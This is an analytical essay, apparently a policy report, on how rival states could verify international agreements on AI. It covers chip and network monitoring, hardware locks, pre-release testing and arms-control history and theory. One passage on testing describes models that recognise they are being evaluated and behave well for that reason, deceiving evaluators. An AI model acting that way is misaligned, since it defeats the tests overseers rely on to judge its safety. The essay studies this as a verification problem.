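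Two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes that physically tap the cables. A 2026 working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that combines such taps with repeated computation and physical monitoring of the site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The prototypes make that estimate more believable, but they are far from a full system that could withstand a government trying to defeat it.

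### Six layers of evidence

No single verification method covers everything, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to combine several. It considers rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier has to establish four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large hidden data centres exist. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence, each of which could eventually cover all four.

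| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Basic versions exist, but secure ones need years of work |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | Prototypes exist |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
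| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use |

Evading one layer of verification can make a government easier to catch through another. A government would need engineers to find a weakness in its chips' security features and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might tell someone. Hiding a data centre from satellites requires unusual construction, which brings in more contractors who could talk.

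However, a state that wants to cheat can choose the violation that is least likely to be detected. Suppose that three layers of verification each have a 50% chance of catching a false description of a training run. If they fail independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if only one layer looks for hidden data centres, and it finds them 30% of the time, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection would be about 30%. Spending more on monitoring known sites would not raise that figure.

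The chip-based layer would eventually give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could get around the security in current chips. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians can attach some types of taps and sensors to existing chips without replacing them. But fairly precise checks might require one device for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them.

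A survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, reached similar conclusions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, released more widely in June 2025), Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of methods need years of research and development. They are more optimistic about a sudden crisis, because physical access can often replace technology. If governments allowed it, inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

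The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Baker and colleagues want several independent layers so that no single failure defeats the whole system, while Scher and Thiergart stress how much a willing government could offer before the technology is ready. Both would rather track chips than rely on spotting secret buildings. The field has advanced since they wrote, but not enough to change their main judgement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

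### What employees could reveal

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology and can provide evidence about every kind of limit, and about what a company's leaders intend to do next.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run a secure office near each AI company. The company would regularly send relevant employees there, each for the same length of time, so that managers could not tell who had reported something. Employees could read the company's declarations about their work and say whether they were true. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets, and the verifier could offer whistleblowers money or asylum. Interviews could also expose employees who are trying to keep a secret, if their answers contradict one another.

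Large AI projects involve many people whom verifiers could question. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. If the company needed only 20 people, the chance would be 18%.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a reason not to rely on such figures. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet had violated the convention for 14 years before Pasechnik defected. In a closed state that watches its scientists and punishes disclosure, the chance per person may be far below 1%. A formal programme with regular private meetings should work better than waiting for defectors, but the suspected state has to allow it. Whistleblowing would also probably reveal more about American companies than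 Chinese ones, because American employees face milder penalties and can go to a free press. Baker and colleagues also note that companies may need fewer people as AI does more of their engineering.

### Permission locks on compute

The methods described so far detect a violation after it has begun. Belfield suggested that rivals could also build locks into their chips, so that neither side could use its chips for certain purposes unless the other agreed.

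Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would monitor the data going in and out and block work that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above the permitted size. An agreed number of parties would have to approve any change to the rules. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, though Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants for such research in 2024.

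Chip locks are attractive because they could keep working after deployment, when the leading state's promises become hardest to believe. They might stop the leader from breaking its promises, whereas an inspector can only report that it has. This protection would last only until the leader made enough new chips without locks or learned to remove the locks from existing chips, and a very capable AI might help it do both.

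A lock also gives a rival power over chips that hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on. Governments may fear that the rival would withhold permission in a crisis. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which each state licenses its own chips and the verifier can only see that it has done so. That would be easier to accept, but it would only detect violations, not prevent them. In either version, the lock can apply only rules that a machine can check. It could require a model to pass a test before training continued, but it couldn't detect whether the model's users were honest about their purposes.

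### Tests before release

To test a model, the verifier needs access from its developer. The verifier must also make sure that it is testing the right model, that neither side learns the other's secrets, and that the result is informative.

Engineers have made the most progress on protecting secrets during verification. Lawfare describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of the organisations without revealing any party's data to the others. The trial used hardware designed to run only a program that everyone has approved and to release only its result. The same technique could show that a company released the same model it had tested. However, the participants in this trial were cooperating, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against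 a hostile government with large resources.

No government currently has this kind of access to a rival's models. According to The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies during training, but American law does not require it. Both arrangements apply to a country's own companies, and letting in evaluators from a rival state would be a much larger step.

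The hardest problem is interpreting test results. A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. The written reasoning of recent models sometimes includes statements that they may be in a test. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that the models would have behaved worse if they had not suspected a test.

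Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test and so pass it more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a verifier thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes 95% of the time. If an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test would pass 20% of the time, a pass should raise the verifier's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass should raise that confidence only to 54%. Even a perfectly secure testing procedure would not solve this problem, because it would establish only that the right model passed.

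China's latest AI safety framework also lists the risk that models will deceive evaluators, so each government would have reason to doubt a good test result from the other's models. A bad result would be more useful, because a rival could show it to the developer and ask for an explanation.

### Research, uses and goals

A verifier could read published papers, question scientists and check the computing logs of declared laboratories to see what research they are doing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also monitor where AI researchers work. None of this would reliably catch a small team that kept a discovery to itself, because ideas need no chips and early experiments may need few. A secret improvement in training methods would also weaken the other limits, because it would let a state do more with the chips that inspectors have counted.

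Limits on use are difficult to verify for another reason. Suppose an agreement permits medical research and bans weapons research. A verifier with full records of what people asked a model and how it answered could search for obviously forbidden requests. But a question about how a toxin affects cells could come from a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and the difference lies in what people do with the answer outside the data centre.

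Some checks are easy to carry out, but they reveal little. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers ways of confirming what buyers do with American chips. One is to compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, which the report rates as relatively established and not invasive. This might expose a furniture maker with 5,000 AI chips, but it would not expose a drug company with a hidden weapons project. Another is to audit how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, which the report rates as novel and relatively invasive.

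Verifiers would also have to know about every copy of the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but running one copy takes far fewer, and most of the methods in Baker and colleagues' report do not reliably cover activity on that scale. The most promising solution Scher and Thiergart describe is to keep the model's files inside a heavily guarded data centre and monitor everything there. A government that accepted this could not put the model into a drone or a submarine. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles. Rivals may fear AI in weapons more than any other use.

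An AI system's goals are even harder to verify, because its developer may not know them. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare the problem with verifying the INF Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. AI has no equivalent measurement. Some researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

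Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to follow agreed principles, including refusing to help break international agreements. They think a few years of substantial effort would probably make this feasible for the systems of their time, but that it could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Even if a system had exactly the promised goals, its government could later train it to have different ones.

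### Military and civilian uses that look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a general explanation of why some technologies are harder to control than others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so that fact alone cannot explain the difference. The paper classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy depend on each technology.

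Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have few other uses, so states have found it relatively easy to agree limits on them. A civilian nuclear plant can hide military work, but the nuclear industry is fairly small, so states have tolerated intrusive inspections, which expose little else. Ships are used throughout the economy, but warships look different from cargo ships, so rivals can check limits on warships mostly from a distance.

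Prospects for agreement are worst for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspections close enough to detect cheating would also reveal many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it.

By these criteria, general-purpose AI belongs in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and switching between them may take only a new instruction. The same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, so an inspector looking for weapons work could learn a great deal about all of them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that these problems make each other worse in AI, because closer monitoring exposes more secrets and protecting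 those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance.

Parts of AI are easier to control than the whole. An inspector can count chips without seeing what they run. Very large training runs still take place at relatively few sites, so checking a rule about them is more like a nuclear inspection than checking a rule about everyday use would be. Digital fingerprints and secure test facilities aim to get AI out of the dead zone by letting a verifier learn whether a rule has been kept and almost nothing else. If these methods work against a determined government, Vaynman and Volpe's pattern need not hold for AI. Their theory also covers only obstacles that come from the technology itself, and frightened governments might accept more exposure than they have in the past.

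### What remains to be taken on trust

The table below rates the checks that a US-China agreement might include within a few years if both governments cooperated and engineers solved the main problems with taps and secure test facilities. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Limit | Who must grant access | Reliability of the check | What each side must still take on trust |
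|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Chip-making countries and data-centre owners, but nobody for satellites | Good for new chips and large sites, poor for small or hidden sites | The rival did not hide chips before the agreement began |
| Large training runs | Data-centre owners and their governments | Fairly good at monitored sites | No run is taking place elsewhere or spread across many small sites |
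| Tests before release | The developer | Good on whether the right model took the test, poor on what the result means | The model behaves the same way outside tests |
| Research | Laboratories and their staff | Poor | Nobody is hiding an important discovery |
| Permitted uses | Everyone who runs a copy of the model | Fair for large-scale use at monitored sites, poor for military use and stray copies | Users are honest about their purposes, and no secret copies exist |
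| The system's goals | The developer | Very poor | The system has the goals its developer describes, and no later government will change them |

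## How far trust can replace verification

Verifiers could catch some violations of an AI agreement fairly reliably but would rarely catch others. A government deciding whether to sign therefore must judge how reliable the checks need to be, given how much it trusts its rival.

### How much detection a level of trust requires

Adding the detection probability, d, to the assurance game gives a rough answer. If a state discovers cheating early enough to respond, it can protect itself and get P, the payoff from mutual hostility. If it finds out too late, it gets S, the payoff from being exploited. Its expected loss from cooperating with an untrustworthy rival therefore falls from P − S to (1 − d)(P − S). If its other payoffs stay the same, a trustworthy state will cooperate when

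1 − d ≤ t(R − T) / [(1 − t)(P − S)]

The left side is the chance that a violation is not detected in time, and the right side is the largest such chance the state can accept. That limit rises in proportion to the odds that the rival is trustworthy. If the state raises those odds from even to two to one, it can accept twice the chance of missing a violation.

In the earlier example with S = −10, R − T was 1 and P − S was 12. A state with 50% trust in its rival would then need checks that catch cheating about 92% of the time. With 80% trust, it would need a 67% detection rate, and above about 92% trust, it would need no checks. The table shows the lowest acceptable detection probability for other levels of trust and losses.

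| Trust in the rival | Little to lose (S = 0) | Much to lose (S = −10) | Nearly everything to lose (S = −100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 80% | None needed | 67% | 96% |
| 90% | None needed | 25% | 91% |

Trust is a good substitute for checks in the first column and a poor one in the last. If S is −100, raising trust from 50% to 90%, which would be an enormous change between rivals, lowers the detection rate a state needs only from 99% to 91%. The three independent checks in the earlier example, which together caught 87.5% of violations, would still not be enough.

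### Detection as a deterrent

So far the untrustworthy rival cheats whatever the checks are like. In practice it may keep the agreement because it expects to get caught. Suppose it gets T′ if it cheats without detection, and P if the other side catches it and the agreement collapses. It will comply when

d ≥ (T′ − R) / (T′ − P)

With R at 4 and P at 2, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would get 6 from undetected cheating. If the state would get 50, the chance has to be at least 96%.

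A government that was sure its checks met this second threshold could sign without trusting its rival at all. But T′ depends on what the rival thinks it could gain, which the government has to guess and can misjudge, as American officials did over germ weapons in 1972. Checks that catch half of all violations would deter a rival that put T′ at 6, but if the rival put it at 10, the checks would have to catch 75%.

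Both formulas are illustrations, and they leave out some important things, including false alarms. If an honest state had a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm each year, an agreement would have about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, and any false alarm might end the agreement. The formulas also describe only a single decision. In a long relationship, a state that complies keeps the benefits of future cooperation, which makes cheating less attractive, but it can also wait to cheat until the gain is largest. Finally, the formulas hold intentions fixed, although a new government may want different things from the one that signed.

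### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that with enough monitoring, a state would catch cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. Rivals who lack trust could then simply agree to more inspections, so Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so often refuse that much monitoring.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. The watching state offers better terms in return for compliance and withdraws them if it catches the other arming. A deal can deter secret arming only if

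δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]Z ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight both states put on the next period. Z is the total value a deal creates for the two states, which is the most a cheating state can lose. G is what that state gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side the expected gain. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a state can arm faster or would gain more from the new weapon.

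This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspectors see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. If the watching state learns enough, it may gain more by using what it knows than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will not let it learn that much. If inspectors need enough access to catch 80% of violations, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough to catch 60%, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

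### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Captured recordings show Saddam Hussein and his officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly examine one without learning about the other. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

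Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain opposed such inspections largely because they would have exposed how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

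During the Cold War, an attempt in 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed, but the SALT I talks succeeded once each side could count the other's silos by satellite. The talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled because the United States demanded the right to search almost anywhere. They succeeded after it dropped that demand and proposed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals' secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than it protected Soviet power.

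The interwar comparison is the most convincing, because the same governments at the same time accepted limits on the weapons they could watch from outside and rejected limits on the others. However, Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments, so limits without inspections were not a complete success. The Iraqi evidence about Saddam's fears is strong, but the paper's conclusion that full inspections would have prevented the war is weaker, because Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended and Washington was already trying to overthrow Saddam. In the missile talks, the inspection plan improved while Gorbachev was also changing Soviet policy, so greater trust may explain part of the result.

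The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases were important. The trade-off did not necessarily cause that spending.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. The digital fingerprints and secure test facilities proposed for AI have the same purpose. Both states would have to trust that the inspector was honest and that the other side had not infiltrated it, and in Iraq that trust broke down. AI could improve the monitoring of other weapons, but it could also expose more secrets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes Vaynman's study of when that tradeoff is worthwhile.

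### When rivals accept lighter monitoring

Some arms agreements rely on little more than each state's reports about itself. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, attributes this to governments' prior beliefs about each other, which affect how much monitoring they want.

Governments that trust each other often see no need for a formal agreement. If a change of leader or unrest in one country makes the other less sure, it may "hedge" by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring. Governments that expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing. If political upheaval makes one wonder whether its rival has changed, it may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. In both cases the agreement comes from doubt about the other government. Vaynman argues that a government needs only to think its old opinion might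 be wrong, without knowing whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

The trust formula gives a similar pattern when a state has little to lose. With S at 0, a fall in trust from 90% to 60% raises the detection a state needs from 0% to 25%, which light monitoring might provide. A rise in trust from 10% to 40% lowers it from 94% to 67%, which is demanding but perhaps possible. With S at −10, the state needs 88% detection after the same fall and 94% after the same rise. If AI raises the stakes that far, even governments that used to trust each other would need intensive monitoring, and the light agreements Vaynman describes would be too weak.

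### What "effective" verification means

American officials have never required certainty in verifying arms control treaties. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), the Reagan administration thought this standard too lax because the Soviet Union might break rules in ways that brought it no military advantage but still made the United States look weak. The administration's "effective" standard also covered these lesser violations.

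The two standards were close in practice. Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful missile force unnoticed. Officials now generally use "effective" to mean something like the older standard.

This test allows for a good deal of undetected cheating, as long as it does not matter much. It suits nuclear rivals with thousands of warheads, since a few more change little. How strictly officials apply it also depends on what they assume about the other side. During the Cold War, American analysts imagined elaborate Soviet schemes for hiding missiles and designed inspections to expose them. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads and had no verification provisions of its own. Defence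 Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading it. He added that the United States no longer sized its forces according to Russia's, so a Russian violation would give it no reason to respond.

Rumsfeld's argument fits the first column of the table, where a moderately trusted rival needs no checks. By contrast, when the Secretary of State reports to Congress on whether an arms control proposal is verifiable, US law requires the Secretary to assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the proposal does not expressly prohibit (LegalFix, *§ 2577. Verification of compliance*). The law governs how officials describe the risk, and a president may still accept it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) likewise advised officials to admit when they could not verify an agreement effectively and then to decide whether it was worth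 having anyway.

### Iklé's question: what follows detection?

Detecting a violation achieves nothing if nobody responds to it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and developed it the next year in "After Detection—What?" He thought a determined violator would consider whether it could discourage, avoid or absorb the other side's reaction (Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

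Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and doubted that governments would keep up economic sanctions that got in the way of other policies. He divided military responses into "restorative" and "punitive" ones. A restorative response returns the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because the cheat gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing if it is caught. A punitive response, such as a larger military build-up, leaves the cheat worse off than before it signed. The injured state must show that it is ready to pay for this and to risk a more intense arms race.

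Under the deterrence formula, a restorative response leaves a state caught cheating with P, the payoff from hostility. If the agreement was worth no more to that state than hostility, so that R equals P, only certain detection will deter it. If the agreement was worth more, losing it is already a penalty. For a state with a T′ of 50, a punitive response that lowered the payoff for being caught from 2 to −10 would reduce the probability of detection needed to deter cheating from 96% to 77%.

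Detection deters a state from cheating only if the state also expects a response. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations but the state thinks there is only an even chance that anyone would act, it expects a 45% chance of facing a response, which is too low to deter even a state with a T′ of 6. Woolf recounts that many American analysts opposed arms treaties during the Cold War because they believed the United States would detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing, lacking either the weapons or the will.

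Agreements with many members make this harder. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the accuser. Washington failed to convince many of its friends that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and it later failed to convince them that a factory it had bombed in Sudan had made weapons. In a multilateral AI agreement, a country with no AI industry might see little reason to sanction a major trading partner over a training run it could not evaluate for itself.

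### If an AI lead could come quickly

Nobody knows how fast a state could turn a secret AI project into a dangerous lead. Predictions of how long this would take once AI does AI research by itself range from days to years. The models can still show what would follow from each prediction.

A project's speed affects both parts of the American standard. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret project, and the other side needs six months to respond. If the project takes two years, a discovery in any of the first 18 months is early enough, and d is 85%. If it takes nine months, the discovery must come in the first three, and d falls to 27%. If it takes less than six months, d is zero, because even a discovery on the first day would be too late.

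The meaning of "militarily significant" also changes. If a single training run could produce a decisive system, inspectors would have to detect every one.

Coe and Vaynman reach a result that seems to contradict this. In their model, if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else of military value, a deal is possible however fast the arming state could move. The watching state would see a violation immediately and could respond as fast as it could without a deal, so signing leaves it no worse off. This holds only if the agreement has not weakened the watching state's ability to respond. If it had shut down data centres and let its research teams break up, it would lose months restarting. Keeping the chips and staff ready would avoid that delay, but would also let the state violate the agreement quickly itself.

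Nuclear negotiators usually dealt with this by leaving time to respond. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, note that American and Russian treaties were generally robust enough to survive a significant violation while the other side prepared its response. For AI, governments could set the permitted level of capability well below the dangerous one, so that a state that cheated would have further to go before reaching it. Like staged deployment, this would help little against a sudden jump in capability, and the states would give up more useful AI.

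Iklé's question is hardest to answer after deployment. Nobody could punish a state that had gained a decisive advantage, so even perfect detection would count as zero in both formulas. A victim with surviving nuclear weapons might still respond, but it would have to threaten nuclear catastrophe because the other state broke its promise.

### Substitutes and complements

The formulas treat trust and verification as substitutes, because a state with more of one needs less of the other. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, come close to this position. They argue that states often negotiate without trusting each other to comply, and that each instead needs evidence that the other sees a benefit in the agreement.

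Others think verification works well only if some goodwill already exists. Podvig and Woolf support this with three disputes in which the technical evidence mattered less than whether the governments wanted to keep the agreement.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 missile defence treaty because it stood far inside the country instead of on the border facing outward. It was badly suited to guiding interceptors, so the military danger was small, but the Reagan administration pursued the violation for years, which also helped it defend its own missile defence plans. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar tracked satellites and let three members of the US Congress visit in 1987. They doubted this, but also doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it because he wanted a new treaty on long-range missiles, which the US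 Senate might not have approved otherwise.

A more serious problem caused almost no dispute. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty, signed in 1991, barred states from adding warheads to existing missiles, and the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. Washington chose not to object. Since inspectors could not tell the two missiles apart, the governments agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container.

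The third dispute, over Russia's new cruise missile, ended the INF Treaty. The United States made its accusation public in 2014 but did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. The treaty's commission did not formally discuss the accusation until late 2016. The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit a violation before discussing a remedy, and Russia said it did not know what it was supposed to have done. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing, but by then neither government was willing to do much to save the treaty.

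Political will differs from trust. American officials may have overlooked the RS-24 because they no longer worried much about Russian warheads, whatever they thought of Russian honesty. But trust does affect how a reasonable government reads an ambiguous signal. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm for 67% of states that cheat and 5% of honest states. If a government thought its rival was 50% likely to be honest before the alarm, it should now put the chance of cheating at 93%. If it thought 80%, it should put the chance at 77%, and if it thought 95%, at only 41%. The first government might reasonably withdraw from the agreement, while the last should ask for an explanation.

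When governments are deciding whether to sign an agreement, better verification can make up for weaker trust. Once the agreement is running, verification depends on cooperation, because the inspected state has to admit inspectors and answer their questions, and the other side has to accept reasonable explanations. If relations collapse, a state will probably get less verification when it needs more, as happened to the United States when Russia stopped the New START inspections. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors inside data centres would have the same weakness.

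### The case against signing

Sceptics think looking for the right mixture of trust and checks is a mistake when rivals want incompatible things. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so, so an agreement would restrain only the side that took it seriously. American officials had hoped the 1972 missile defence treaty would discourage Moscow from expanding its missile forces, but Moscow expanded them after signing. Trachtenberg shares the Cold War critics' view that arms control works best when states need it least, and he supports talking to rivals but not negotiating with them.

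There is good evidence for part of this. Podvig and Woolf accept that several treaties mostly confirmed forces the two sides would have chosen anyway. They also report that most experts think better relations preceded the big missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 and helped produce them. Egel and Vaynman, however, use the 1987 treaty as an example of success in tense times. Each account describes part of the history, since the talks began when relations were very bad and succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power.

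Past cheating is a weaker objection to a new agreement than sceptics suggest. The United States signed the INF Treaty while the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was unresolved, and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had promised to destroy.

Rivals can also sign the same agreement for different reasons. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: reducing weapons generally, making a surprise attack less tempting, and gaining an advantage over a rival. Successful agreements have often served several of these purposes at once, for different people. Trachtenberg may be right that Moscow wanted the 1972 treaty to hold back American technology. The treaty could still have been in the American interest, but American officials should not have taken the Soviet signature as a sign of shared beliefs.

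In the deterrence formula, a hostile state complies if it values the agreement enough and cheating is risky enough. Its wider ambitions matter because they affect T′. China and the United States could disagree about nearly everything and still both benefit from an agreement that made a loss of control over AI less likely. Each would have to believe that the danger was real and that the other believed this too.

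*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that governments have to want a deal before inspection becomes the main difficulty, and that today's nuclear powers do not yet fear the consequences of failure enough to want one. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten their predecessors. Leaders also worry that if they seem eager for arms control, they will have to make concessions elsewhere, such as over Ukraine.

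A government can hide this reluctance behind arguments about inspection. The preface to Allan Krass's book on verification notes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. A government that demands near-certain detection in an AI agreement may have enough at stake to need it, as in the last column of the table. Or it may expect to win the race and prefer not to say so. Its rival could find out which by offering the requested access and seeing whether the government then demands more.

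## Designs for a jointly agreed deployment

Suppose a company has built an AI system that can do scientific research largely by itself. The system could speed up work on medicines and clean energy, but it could also help design weapons. Several governments have promised to decide together whether the company may release it to universities and businesses. Proposed designs for such an agreement differ in who would make that decision, and therefore in how much other states would have to accept or take on trust.

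| Design | Who must acquiesce | What states must trust | What inspectors verify | Who could block the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One international project | Every state that closes its own project | The project's managers and host country | Nobody runs a rival project | Any member or a majority, depending on the voting rule |
| National projects that monitor each other | Each rival, to the other's project | Neither is hiding its best system | Large training runs and tests | The developer's own government |
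| An American-led project with allies | China, Russia and other outsiders | American restraint | Whatever the project shows outsiders | The United States |
| An AI inspectorate with chip controls | States that import chips | The chip suppliers' fairness | National safety rules and large data centres | The national regulator |
| A halt led by the United States and China | Nearly everyone else | Neither will abuse its veto | Chips, training and research | The United States or China |
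| Sharing in return for restraint | The lagging state | What the leader does with its last breakthrough | Very little, in some cases | The leader |

### One international project

States could close their separate projects and build advanced AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory. Each government's scientists would work inside the project and could see what it was training. Inspectors would still have to check that no member had kept a secret project at home.

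The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which examines the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But the two main powers could not agree on when the United States should give up its bombs. It would do so only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed at the start. A joint AI project would have the same difficulty, because the leading state would have to hand over its best models before it could be sure the others had closed their own projects.

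In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) rejects a joint American and Chinese project as "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals have worked together at CERN and on the International Space Station, but those projects have little military value. A joint AI laboratory would give each side's spies access to a strategic technology. Members would also have to trust the host country not to seize the data centres, and any member that left could take home what its scientists had learned.

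Members would need a voting rule to decide whether to release the research system. If every member had to agree, any of them could block the release. If each state had one vote, small countries could outvote the United States and China together, which neither would probably accept. Votes could instead depend on how much each state had paid, as they partly do at the International Monetary Fund. The two powers would probably insist on vetoes, and the project might then build a system that its members could never agree to release.

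### National projects that monitor one another

Rivals could instead keep their own projects and tell each other about them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as an early step toward a much stricter treaty. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially describe their most consequential systems, including what each could do and where it ran. They would also give advance notice of large training runs and deployments.

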